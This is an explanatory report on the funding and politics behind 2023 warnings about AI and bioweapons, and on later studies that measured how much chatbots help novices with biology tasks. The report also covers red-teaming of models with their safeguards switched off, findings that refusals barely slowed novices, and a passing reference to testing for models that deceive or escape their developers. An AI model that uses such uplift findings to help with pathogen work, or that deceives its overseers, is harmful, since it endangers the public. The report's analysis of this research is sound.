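Open Philanthropy had close connections with both OpenAI and Anthropic. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, then joined OpenAI's board. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

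These were real conflicts of interest, because people who decided which policy work to fund had money, relatives or legal duties at companies that the policies would affect. In Bordelon's October article, Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered the suspicion of a financial motive by arguing that rules for frontier models would create "unique hurdles and costs" for rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so would help smaller competitors. Venkatasubramanian disagreed. He thought the network was telling lawmakers to be "scared out of your mind" while presenting itself as their only source of help, and he expected licensing to favour the leading companies.

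Levine's argument is about who would gain from the rules, which depends on how governments write them. It does not remove the conflict of interest, since an official who owns shares in a company has one even when ruling against it. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, the Washington Examiner reported.

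Effective altruists who discussed the October article online disagreed about how fair it was. Some thought Bordelon had held the movement's critics to a lower standard of proof than its defenders. Several pointed out that the movement had written a great deal about the questions Venkatasubramanian raised. One commenter said it was reasonable to raise the investments, the board seats and the marriage, but saw a 70 per cent chance that Horizon would look no worse than other foundations and companies that court Congress. Another considered the foundation's influence in Congress a fact, and blamed the movement for explaining its fears in jargon to readers who already shared them.

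The money also affected how many independent voices lawmakers heard. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, testified to the House Science Committee (2023) on 22 June, two months after Open Philanthropy made a large gift to RAND. By October the same committee had a fellow whose salary the foundation funded. A member who heard about catastrophic risk from a witness, a staff member and a think-tank report might have counted three separate opinions when one donor funded all three. That is a good reason to give less weight to the number of people repeating a warning, but not to the evidence for it.

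### RAND and the executive order

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, to spend as Matheny chose. He used it to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order. By May 2024 the foundation's website also showed a $14 million gift for RAND's work on biosecurity, which it classed under pandemic preparedness. That money was also to be spent at Matheny's discretion, and was partly meant to bring new people into the field. The three gifts add up to $30 million, but the Daily Beast gave a total of $25 million.

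RAND has nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. The two gifts for emerging technology in 2023 came to less than five per cent of that revenue. RAND as a whole could have managed without them, but its new work on AI may have depended on them heavily. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists a further $2.5 million.

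The best evidence of RAND's part in the order comes from Matheny, who told staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and "a key executive action" that the White House would announce the following week. Bordelon reported that RAND employees had given the White House substantial written drafts, above all for section 4. That section, on safety and security, required companies to report to the government on the training and testing of their most powerful models. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

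The next year, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Alstott directed RAND's technology and security centre, and Bordelon had also reported that he circulated a proposal for licensing AI models. The match between the testimony and the order could be a coincidence, or could reflect ideas that officials already held when they consulted RAND. Together with Matheny's remark, though, it makes a strong case that RAND influenced section 4. The order required companies to file reports but did not adopt the licensing proposal that Alstott had circulated.

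It is harder to show that Open Philanthropy's money produced this influence. Matheny held senior technology and national security posts in Biden's White House until June 2022, before the foundation's 2023 gifts to RAND, so he had little need for a donor to introduce him there. Alstott gave his recommendations in a public hearing. The order also covered many subjects that nobody has linked to RAND or its donors. For example, the White House described in it how AI had deepened discrimination "from hiring to housing to healthcare", which was also the ethics scholars' complaint.

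Much of Cruz's letter is given to accusing RAND of helping the administration to censor Americans, so it should not be taken as a neutral account. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", when its money is Moskovitz and Tuna's. He wrote that Matheny was one of the five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board. That was true when Biden signed the order, but Matheny left the trust in December 2023, nine months before the letter. Anthropic said he left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz was more accurate about Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time for RAND and was on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Two people at RAND thus had formal duties at leading labs while RAND was advising the White House on rules for those labs.

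### Biosecurity researchers and their funding

For the late-December article, Bordelon spoke to biosecurity researchers, some of them anonymous, who said that Open Philanthropy's money had pushed their field towards studying catastrophic risks. Nancy Connell, a microbiologist who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, described this kind of pressure there, but the centre denied it.

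Money can have this effect even if every researcher is honest. A scientist who needs a grant will tend to pick a question that the donor cares about. If one of the biggest donors cares most about engineered pandemics, scientists will write more papers on them, and perhaps fewer on ordinary outbreaks. Counting the papers that warn of engineered pandemics is then a poor way to judge how worried biologists would be if someone else were paying. Any particular paper may still be correct, and a reader has to judge it by its methods.

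The foundation's records show that money and people reached the field, but not who is right about Johns Hopkins. Two of the fifteen fellows in the 2022 class went to the Center for Health Security. Some of the foundation's biosecurity grants, though, went to work that would be useful in any epidemic, including $450,000 over three years recommended for Brown University's Pandemic Center and $754,525 for a study in South Africa of far-UVC light, a type of ultraviolet light that may disinfect indoor air. Deciding between Connell and the centre would require comparing the centre's research plans from before and after the grants. The fear of retaliation that two of Bordelon's sources expressed suggests that the donor had a lot of influence in a small field, whether or not it ever punished a critic.

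### Investigations after 2023

In July 2024 Cruz asked four federal bodies whether outside organisations had paid for staff to carry out Biden's order. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, the agencies had reported finishing all the required actions but had hired only 150 people into AI jobs, and Cruz wanted to know who had done the work. He suspected that they had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and non-profits lend staff to the government and keep paying them. In his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he cited Bordelon's October article for the concern that such fellows served their funders, and concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside". His evidence was mostly that Moskovitz and Eric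 Schmidt, a former head of Google, had paid for staff.

Cruz had a stronger point about transparency. As Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in 2022 that the government lacked complete data on these staff loans and did not know how often agencies used them. The auditors also saw advantages in the loans, which can bring in skills that agencies lack. Open Philanthropy had published its first list of fellows voluntarily, and another donor could have withheld such a list.

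Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, described how Schmidt's philanthropic organisation had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. That office later published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is about discrimination and privacy. Most of the people who distrusted Horizon's fellows would not say that Schmidt's money discredits the Blueprint, and they would be right. Warnings about bioweapons have to be judged by the same standard.

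By late 2025 the accusation had grown well beyond staff. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, claimed Open Philanthropy had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He pointed to a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms, against 39 per cent in the United States. But many other differences between the two countries could explain the gap, and the poll did not measure whether respondents had seen work the foundation funded. Fortune also quoted a reply that described the funding as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and benefits of AI. Sacks, a venture capitalist who wanted little regulation, also had an interest in the dispute.

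In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published government records about Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in Biden's White House. Matheny had brought Buchanan in from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. The center received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. The newspaper noted that this doesn't prove the donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Its records show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, which weakens the suggestion that a donor was paying for White House work. Buchanan said the job had complied with all legal and ethics rules and involved reporting only to Biden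 and senior White House staff.

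## The case for issuing the warnings

Records of who paid whom cannot show whether it was right to warn governments in 2023. The people who gave the warnings had arguments for speaking then, and most of those arguments do not depend on that year's chatbots being dangerous.

### Rules for models that did not exist yet

Amodei wanted senators to set policy for the AI of two or three years ahead, which might be radically different from what they could see in July 2023. To show how fast expectations change, he said that only two years earlier people had thought it absurd that an AI system might tell a good joke.

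The argument has force because governments are slow. Suppose it takes three years to pass a law and set up a body to enforce it, and a dangerous model is two and a half years away. People will use the model without rules for six months if lawmakers start at once, but for three years if lawmakers wait until they see it. At the same U.S. Senate hearing, Blumenthal said Congress must not repeat the delay it had allowed over social media. Hawley complained that senators talked a great deal about the big technology companies but never brought a meaningful bill to the floor.

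Some leading researchers also thought there was less time than they had once believed. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, reported that he, Hinton and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had all shortened their estimates of how long AI would take to match the broad abilities of people. He told the senators that it might take a few years or a few decades, and that five years would be really worrying because preparing would take longer. LeCun, however, dismissed the fear of extinction despite his shorter estimate.

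The argument from forecasting depends on how reliable the forecast is. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues, including Amodei, cautioned against expecting rapid progress on a given task just because AI was improving quickly at others. Researchers often choose tasks because they are tractable, so the best-known successes give too optimistic a picture of other tasks. By that reasoning, a steep trend in computing power is weak evidence of how quickly AI will improve at one kind of laboratory work.

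A government can also plan for the forecast being wrong. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed rules triggered by AI reaching certain levels of ability. Requirements would tighten automatically if progress was fast and relax if it slowed. The 25 authors, who included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, wrote that the world had taken decades to confront climate change and that for AI "decades could be too long".

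Their proposal makes a mistaken forecast much less harmful, because companies whose models never reach the danger level never face the strict rules. But someone has to measure whether a model has reached that level, and the authors admitted that the tests of the time could sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but could not reliably rule one out. Amodei gave a similar warning at the hearing, saying that without good measurement the whole regulatory apparatus would be a rubber stamp.

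### A small chance of mass death

People who ask for precautions before there is proof usually reason from how bad the outcome would be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper mostly about loss of control, separates the likelihood of an event from its severity, since an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it would do far more harm. Schumer reasoned similarly after a Senate forum where the experts had disagreed about catastrophe. "When it's that severe, we can't take the risk," he told reporters, according to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*.

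Bengio and colleagues wrote that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". Whether that is true depends on the numbers, as an example shows. All the figures in it are imaginary:

- An epidemic that someone starts with AI's help would kill one million people.
- Safeguards on AI models cost society $1 billion a year and halve the extra risk that AI creates.
- The government will pay up to $10 million to prevent one expected death.

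Expected deaths are the death toll of an attack multiplied by its probability. If *p* is the yearly probability of an attack that would not happen without AI, the safeguards prevent ½ × *p* × 1,000,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing $1 billion by that number gives the cost of preventing one expected death.

| Extra yearly probability of an attack | Expected deaths a year | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented | Worth it at $10 million? |
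|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | $2 million | Yes |
| 1 in 5,000 | 200 | 100 | $10 million | Just |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5 | $200 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.5 | $2 billion | No |

Two people can agree about the death toll, the price and the effect of the safeguards, and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks *p* is a thousand times larger. Pointing out that a million deaths would be terrible doesn't settle their disagreement. Raji's objection is central to the calculation because *p* counts only attacks that AI makes possible. If a chatbot gives an attacker nothing that Google doesn't, *p* is close to zero and the safeguards are a waste of money.

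The same arithmetic supports starting with cheap measures. Suppose a programme of compulsory testing costs $10 million a year and cuts the extra risk by only a tenth. It breaks even at a probability of 1 in 100,000, at which the billion-dollar safeguards would cost far more than their expected benefit. Someone who doubted Amodei's forecast could therefore reasonably have opposed licensing and supported tests, which would also have helped to estimate *p*.

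In 2023 nobody could estimate *p* with any confidence. Brundage and colleagues had argued that disagreement among experts "should not paralyse us from taking precautionary action today". That is reasonable, but acting before there is proof does not excuse anyone from looking for evidence. One anonymous researcher in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* complained that Washington had "skipped entirely over the body of risk research" on whether a risk exists.

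### Practice for the long term

Amodei's defenders and critics can both use one sentence from his written testimony to support their case. He thought the long-term dangers of AI were too abstract and distant for lawmakers to approach easily, so he suggested that they begin with nearer dangers, which would "serve as practice" for the distant ones.

A government that wants to test models for dangerous knowledge of biology has to find competent testers, learn to draw out abilities that a model does not readily show, and decide which results should block a release. It would need to do the same to test for a model that might deceive its developers or escape their control. Anthropic made this argument publicly the day after the hearing. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes the company's biology study, in which experts deliberately tried to get harmful answers out of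 a model, and predicts that the method will be useful for longer-term risks such as deception.

A critic could read the sentence as candour, since Amodei was telling the Senate in a public document that he had a second reason for wanting these tests. If he had meant to use bioweapons as a pretext for a policy about rogue machines, he probably wouldn't have told the senators about it.

The focus on biology can also be read as strategy. Few officials dismiss the threat of biological weapons, whereas many people laughed at the idea of AI wiping out humanity. Anthropic wrote in its post that national security is an area "governments are naturally familiar with". If work on biology is also valuable as practice for something Amodei feared more, he had a reason to press the case for it even where the evidence was weak. A critic might also ask why work on bias could not serve as practice, since bias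 was already happening and Amodei himself had listed it among the short-term risks.

A fair answer to that last question is that tests for bias do not teach a government how to handle findings that are dangerous to publish, or how to stop the release of a model because of what it could do for a criminal. Amodei also wanted the tests to be able to cover bias. Still, both readings fit everything he wrote, and he may well have been both candid and strategic. The policy question is whether testing models for help with bioweapons would be worth doing even without the benefit of practice. A senator who thought loss of control was science fiction needed a separate answer to that question, but the testimony combined the two justifications.

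### Who worried before there was money in it

In February 2018, when Brundage and colleagues published their report, OpenAI was still a non-profit with no commercial product, and Anthropic did not exist. Three of the 26 authors worked at OpenAI, including Amodei. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks. One came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and one from Open Philanthropy. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford a year earlier.

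The report's central argument closely resembles what Amodei told the Senate five years later. Some attacks are rare because they take skilled work. If AI does part of that work, more people can carry them out, more often and against more targets. The main example was spear phishing, in which a criminal researches one victim and writes a message tailored to them. The report grouped threats as digital, physical or political, and included mass surveillance by governments among the political ones.

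Biology was not one of these categories, so the report is much better evidence of early warnings about hacking than of early warnings about bioweapons. It is still good evidence that Amodei worried about the misuse of AI before he had a company to protect. Concern about large biological attacks in general is older still. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Politico that its work on such threats "long predated" its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016.

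Brundage and colleagues also anticipated the later suspicion. They wrote that nobody should use fear of misuse as an excuse for being less open than necessary, for instance "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". They said anyone who did restrict openness should state the reasons publicly so that others could evaluate them.

By 2023 many people outside the companies were also warning about AI. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories to its extinction statement includes Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, Christine Parthemore of the Council on Strategic Risks, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and dozens of professors. McKibben had no obvious financial interest in rules that favoured OpenAI. However, the statement was a single sentence about extinction, and signing it did not commit anyone to a view on whether chatbots would help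 bioterrorists by 2026.

Academics who wrote or testified at more length provide better evidence of outside concern about weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Senate that companies should have to withdraw systems that break rules, and he gave helping terrorists build biological weapons as one example of a violation. Bengio and colleagues listed "making pandemic pathogens widely accessible" among the abilities that outside auditors should look for.

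Some of the academics had competing interests. The paper by Bengio and colleagues discloses that one author advised Google DeepMind and that another joined it after the manuscript was written. Three more led or had co-founded technology companies, and two had posts at RAND. Matheny, whom Amodei had cited in support, was an Anthropic trustee in 2023. So fewer of the voices were independent than the lists of names suggest, but some were, and it is hard to dismiss Bengio and Russell as salesmen.

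Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy defended the early warnings by comparing them with warnings about pandemics. He told Politico that critics had "derided" his foundation's pandemic work as speculative, and that when COVID emerged "we wished we had done more sooner". Hendrycks had made a similar comparison in May, in the Center for AI Safety press release. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a warning because nothing similar has happened recently. But it is weak evidence about AI, because people remember the mocked warnings that came true and forget the ones that didn't. Researchers could also estimate the chance of another pandemic from a long record of natural ones, but they had no such record of attacks that AI had made possible.

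Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the effective altruists, said more bluntly that people who called the focus on AI safety a distraction were "full of it". He argued that effective altruists believed what they were saying, and that groups such as Open Philanthropy had started building a policy network nearly ten years earlier, when hardly anyone else was paying attention. He in turn accused the critics of being part of an ecosystem of "astroturfed activists", meaning a paid campaign presented as a popular one, and pointed to the billions of dollars that donors had spent on diversity causes.

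His point about timing is a real problem for the view that the whole network was a marketing operation for chatbots. His counter-attack is much worse because it repeats the mistake he objected to. A donor's money doesn't refute a finding, whether the finding is about face recognition or pathogens. He dismissed questions about racial bias in face recognition as resting on "cherry-picked examples" without engaging with the published evidence.

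### Interested speakers and secret evidence

Hawley did not accept that good intentions were enough. He asked Amodei about press reports that Google had invested $300 million for at least a tenth of Anthropic, and Amodei agreed that they sounded broadly correct. Amodei said that Google had no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about computer hardware. Hawley replied that what counts as ethical would depend on who controlled the technology.

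Amodei had also tried to explain why he was building something he thought so dangerous. He wrote that AI would bring great benefits, and that adversaries would not give it up if the United States did. He added that the best protections against powerful AI often involved powerful AI, so a safety-minded company should work at the frontier. These are serious arguments, but a company that meant to keep building AI would also want them to be true.

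Sincerity is a poor guide to whether the warnings were right. Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement, said of people in the technology industry who talked about existential threats, "I believe that they believe what they're saying," but he was still unsure whether they were right. People who already feared AI founded Anthropic, so it is no surprise that its leaders are afraid or that they now have money at stake. Amodei also asked for standards that might slow his own business, which is a reason to discount the simplest version of the charge that the warnings were hype that served the labs.

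A speaker who stands to gain from a claim can still be right, and readers can check public evidence regardless of who produced it. But the public cannot read the study Amodei described, so readers have only his word for it, and what he stands to gain affects how far they should trust that word. Google's stake in Anthropic is therefore relevant to how much weight to give his account.

Anthropic released some details with its July post. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours, about a month of full-time work for one person, probing a model without its usual safeguards. They found that it sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert level. Such answers were infrequent in most areas but frequent in others. The company thought that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet alone would, but that the effect was "likely small today".

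The post also lists, as future research, a "very important experiment" to measure how much a model speeds up an attacker compared with a search engine. Anthropic was still planning this comparison, which was needed to answer Raji's objection. The belief that models already offered a little more than the internet therefore rested on experts' judgement. Secrecy was part of the critics' problem, but even a senator who accepted Amodei's offer of a private briefing could not have seen results from this experiment.

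Anthropic had good reason not to publish the questions and answers, which might have shown an attacker where a model was most useful. It could have disclosed a good deal without them:

- how many people took part, how the company chose the experts, and who paid them;
- how a group with a model did against a group with only the internet, in total scores;
- what result would have led the company to withdraw its forecast;
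- the opinion of outside experts who had seen everything and were free to disagree in public.

Amodei told the Senate that officials and private research institutes had found the results "disquieting", but he did not name them, so nobody could ask why.

A RAND study shows that much of this was possible. RAND (2024) had teams of researchers play attackers planning a biological attack. It randomly assigned some teams to use a language model and the internet, and others to use only the internet, and experts scored the plans. The models dated from the summer of 2023, when Amodei testified. RAND had its own ties to Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, but readers who distrust those ties can still examine whether the design was fair.

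The companies have since published much more. In January 2024 OpenAI described a trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates, that compared using GPT-4 and the internet with using the internet alone. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports small controlled studies in which a newer model gave novices some help, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A company trying to frighten people could have left out the finding about those mistakes. Anthropic also now has a public website for research on what AI models mean for national security, including biosecurity.

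These publications came too late to help in 2023, and the delay may have reduced support for legislation. Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement, said in the Politico article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* that being told to fear frontier models was not enough for him to legislate, and that he would first have to know what danger a law was supposed to prevent. Sceptics were unlikely to be easier to persuade than he was.

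The companies also still decide which of their own studies to publish. Russell told the Senate he would not rely on that kind of goodwill, because his team had negotiated a research agreement with a large online platform for three years and the platform backed out at the end. An official at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said about nine other people had told him the same story. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to require access instead, with outside auditors working on site from the start of a model's development.

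## Did the warnings exaggerate what AI could do in biology?

By December 2026 researchers had run many of the experiments that nobody had run in 2023. They had compared people with and without AI at planning an attack, answering hard questions about viruses and doing real laboratory work. The results can be used to test three claims that people often ran together:

- Chatbots already made biological weapons easier to build in 2023.
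- Within two to three years, AI without safeguards might give many more people the means for a large-scale attack. This was Amodei's forecast, and its period ended in July 2026.
- What stops most would-be attackers is a lack of knowledge, so a machine that supplies knowledge removes the main obstacle.

Amodei's forecast leaned heavily on the idea that knowledge is the main obstacle, which scholars of biological weapons had disputed long before ChatGPT.

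### What a real attack requires

To kill many people with a disease, an attacker has to obtain or make a pathogen, produce enough of it and spread it effectively without getting caught. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, studied why even governments have struggled with this. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she drew on interviews with scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes to argue that the scarce resource is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly.

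Scientists mostly acquire practical laboratory knowledge by working beside someone who already has it. Much of this knowledge is spread across a team, so a weapons programme needs managers who can keep specialists together and talking to each other, which secrecy makes harder. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed.

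If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a chatbot mostly gives attackers more text, which they already had. Unlike a manual, though, a chatbot can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which is part of a mentor's job.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, has gone further and disputed that there is a single barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argued that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimated that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher and in weeks without one, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They think the simplest ways to cause harm need only the basic skills. They also noted that American colleges awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022.

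That figure helps their case less than it seems to, because those graduates had teachers, equipment and classmates. It is also irrelevant to the organisational problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described. But many of her examples were state programmes that wanted weapons fit for an army, and a small group with smaller aims might not need as much. Researchers can at least test how fast a beginner can pick up basic skills.

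### How researchers measure uplift

Suppose that 30 out of 100 people with a chatbot draw up a workable plan, and 28 out of 100 do so with only the internet. The chatbot has added just two percentage points, which is called the uplift, even though the first figure looks alarming on its own. The people with only the internet are the control group. Researchers assign people to the groups at random so that one group does not start out cleverer or better trained than the other.

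The choice of task matters just as much. Giving a model an exam is cheap, but the score measures the model's performance, not that of a person using it. Asking people to write a plan is more realistic, though a plan can look good and still fail. Having people do the work in a laboratory is the most realistic test, but it is slow and expensive. These three methods have produced strikingly different results for the same generation of AI.

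### The evidence of 2023 and 2024

The experiment that advocates cited most in 2023 had no control group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Soice, Rocha and colleagues, describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and gave advice on how an untrained person might get one. No matching group of students spent the hour with a search engine instead, and nobody checked whether the advice would have worked. The exercise usefully showed that the chatbots of the day would discuss the subject with anyone who pressed them a little, but it did not measure uplift, meaning how much more a person could do with a chatbot than without one.

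In the November 2023 essay *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn traced the citations on biological risk in a policy paper that argued against releasing the most capable models openly. Most of them led back to the MIT classroom exercise, directly or through other papers that cited it. The strongest of the others were statements by Anthropic about data that outsiders could not see. The number of footnotes made the evidence look broader than it was, because most of them depended on a single uncontrolled exercise. The later paper on Llama 2, whose co-author had defended it on the Effective Altruism Forum, had a similar gap. It compared the ordinary model with a version stripped of its safeguards, so it could show that refusals matter, but it had no group that used only the internet.

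Researchers published proper comparisons in early 2024. In RAND's study, experts found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams with AI and teams without it. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams using one of the two models scored slightly worse and teams using the other scored slightly better. Plans from both groups had serious flaws. One weakness of the study was that the models often refused to answer, so it partly tested their safeguards.

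OpenAI avoided that problem by using a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions directly. On a ten-point scale, access to it raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points among biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 points among students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points among the biologists and 0.41 points among the students. The biologists, who already knew more, seemed to gain more, but none of these gains was large enough to rule out chance.

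Both trials were small and could have missed a modest effect, and neither had participants do laboratory work. They are still the best evidence about the models of 2023. Their results are consistent with what Amodei and Anthropic wrote in July of that year, that the help was incomplete and its effect probably small. They don't support the stronger claim, made by some advocates at the time, that chatbots had already made bioweapons easier to obtain. Raji was closer to the truth about the 2023 models than the people she was criticising.

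### Exam scores

The evidence changed in April 2025, when researchers from SecureBio and elsewhere published the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions about problems that come up in a virology laboratory, many of them with images, and the researchers wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a search engine. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions matched to their own specialities, got 22.1 per cent right on average. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 per cent. It did better than 94 per cent of the experts, according to a later article by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

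This was a remarkable result less than two years after Amodei had called AI's help unreliable. The test was partly an attempt to capture tacit knowledge in writing, so the result is also evidence against the view that chatbots can't provide such knowledge. However, a model that can answer an expert's question may be much less useful to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

Scores have kept rising, but more slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 57.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. Later models that year scored within a few points of that.

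### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made the comparison that Raji's objection called for. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks that were relevant to biosecurity and could be done on a computer ("in silico"). Some participants had AI models and the internet, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

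Trained experts had also attempted four of the eight sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. Scale Labs, the research group that ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, reported that the models' refusals did little to hinder the novices.

A ratio can be misleading without a starting point. Going from 5 to 21 per cent correct and going from 20 to 83 per cent are both roughly fourfold improvements, but they would mean quite different things for safety. The novices using AI also did worse than the models did on their own, so they were losing some of the models' ability by misusing or overruling them. But it is hard to explain away the main finding that AI in 2026 helped beginners far more than a search engine did on questions that can be answered at a desk. The claim that AI only repeats what is on Google no longer holds.

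### Novices in a laboratory

The most important study for judging the forecast is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

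Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose what they needed from a stock list that included many irrelevant items. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August, which included the second anniversary of Amodei's testimony, so it tested the models that existed just as his forecast period began.

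The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference far too small to be statistically significant. AI users did better at four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing human cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded against 55.3 per cent of those without it, but even this gap fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, it was significant, at 79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent.

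When so few people finish, completion rates leave out a lot of information, because they count someone who nearly finished the same as someone who never started. Hong and colleagues therefore also measured partial progress. They split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI had got at least that far. They then pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 per cent credible interval, the range that very probably contains the true figure given the data and the model's assumptions, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 85 per cent that AI helps at all.

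Take a task that 20 per cent of novices would complete without AI. The estimate then works out as follows:

| | Multiplier | Novices out of 100 who complete the task |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 1 | 20 |
| With AI, low end of the range | 0.74 | 15 |
| With AI, best estimate | 1.42 | 28 |
| With AI, high end of the range | 2.62 | 52 |

The best estimate is that AI adds about eight successes for every hundred people who try, but the effect could range from five fewer successes to 32 more. A policymaker would act very differently at each end of that range.

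An attack takes more than one task, so small gains on each could in theory build up. If someone had to complete three such tasks in a row, and success at each was independent of the others, AI would raise the chance of finishing from 8 in 1,000 to about 23 in 1,000, nearly three times as high. But the trial does not show gains multiplying in this way. For the whole three-task sequence, the same statistical model gave a multiplier of only 1.32, and that estimate was also uncertain.

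The result surprised specialists and forecasters with strong track records, who had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they underestimated how hard the work was. According to a METR article by one of the trial's senior authors, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result. So as late as 2025, informed people were overestimating how much AI could help a beginner in a laboratory, probably because its exam scores had been so impressive.

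The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. So few people finished that the researchers had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial team wrote in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the trial gave "some confidence there was not a large effect". The trial was also easier than a real project for both groups, because it left out some of the hardest parts, including getting the materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks.

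The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The trial still produced little evidence that the companies' products were frighteningly powerful.

### Was it really tacit knowledge?

At first sight, the trial supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Models that scored higher than virologists on an exam made no visible difference to who could finish the work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how a movement is done. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

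Some of the results go against the tacit-knowledge argument, however. Specialists had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, but more than half of the people who had only the internet taught themselves to do it. That is good evidence for Jia and colleagues' claim that beginners can learn basic laboratory skills quickly.

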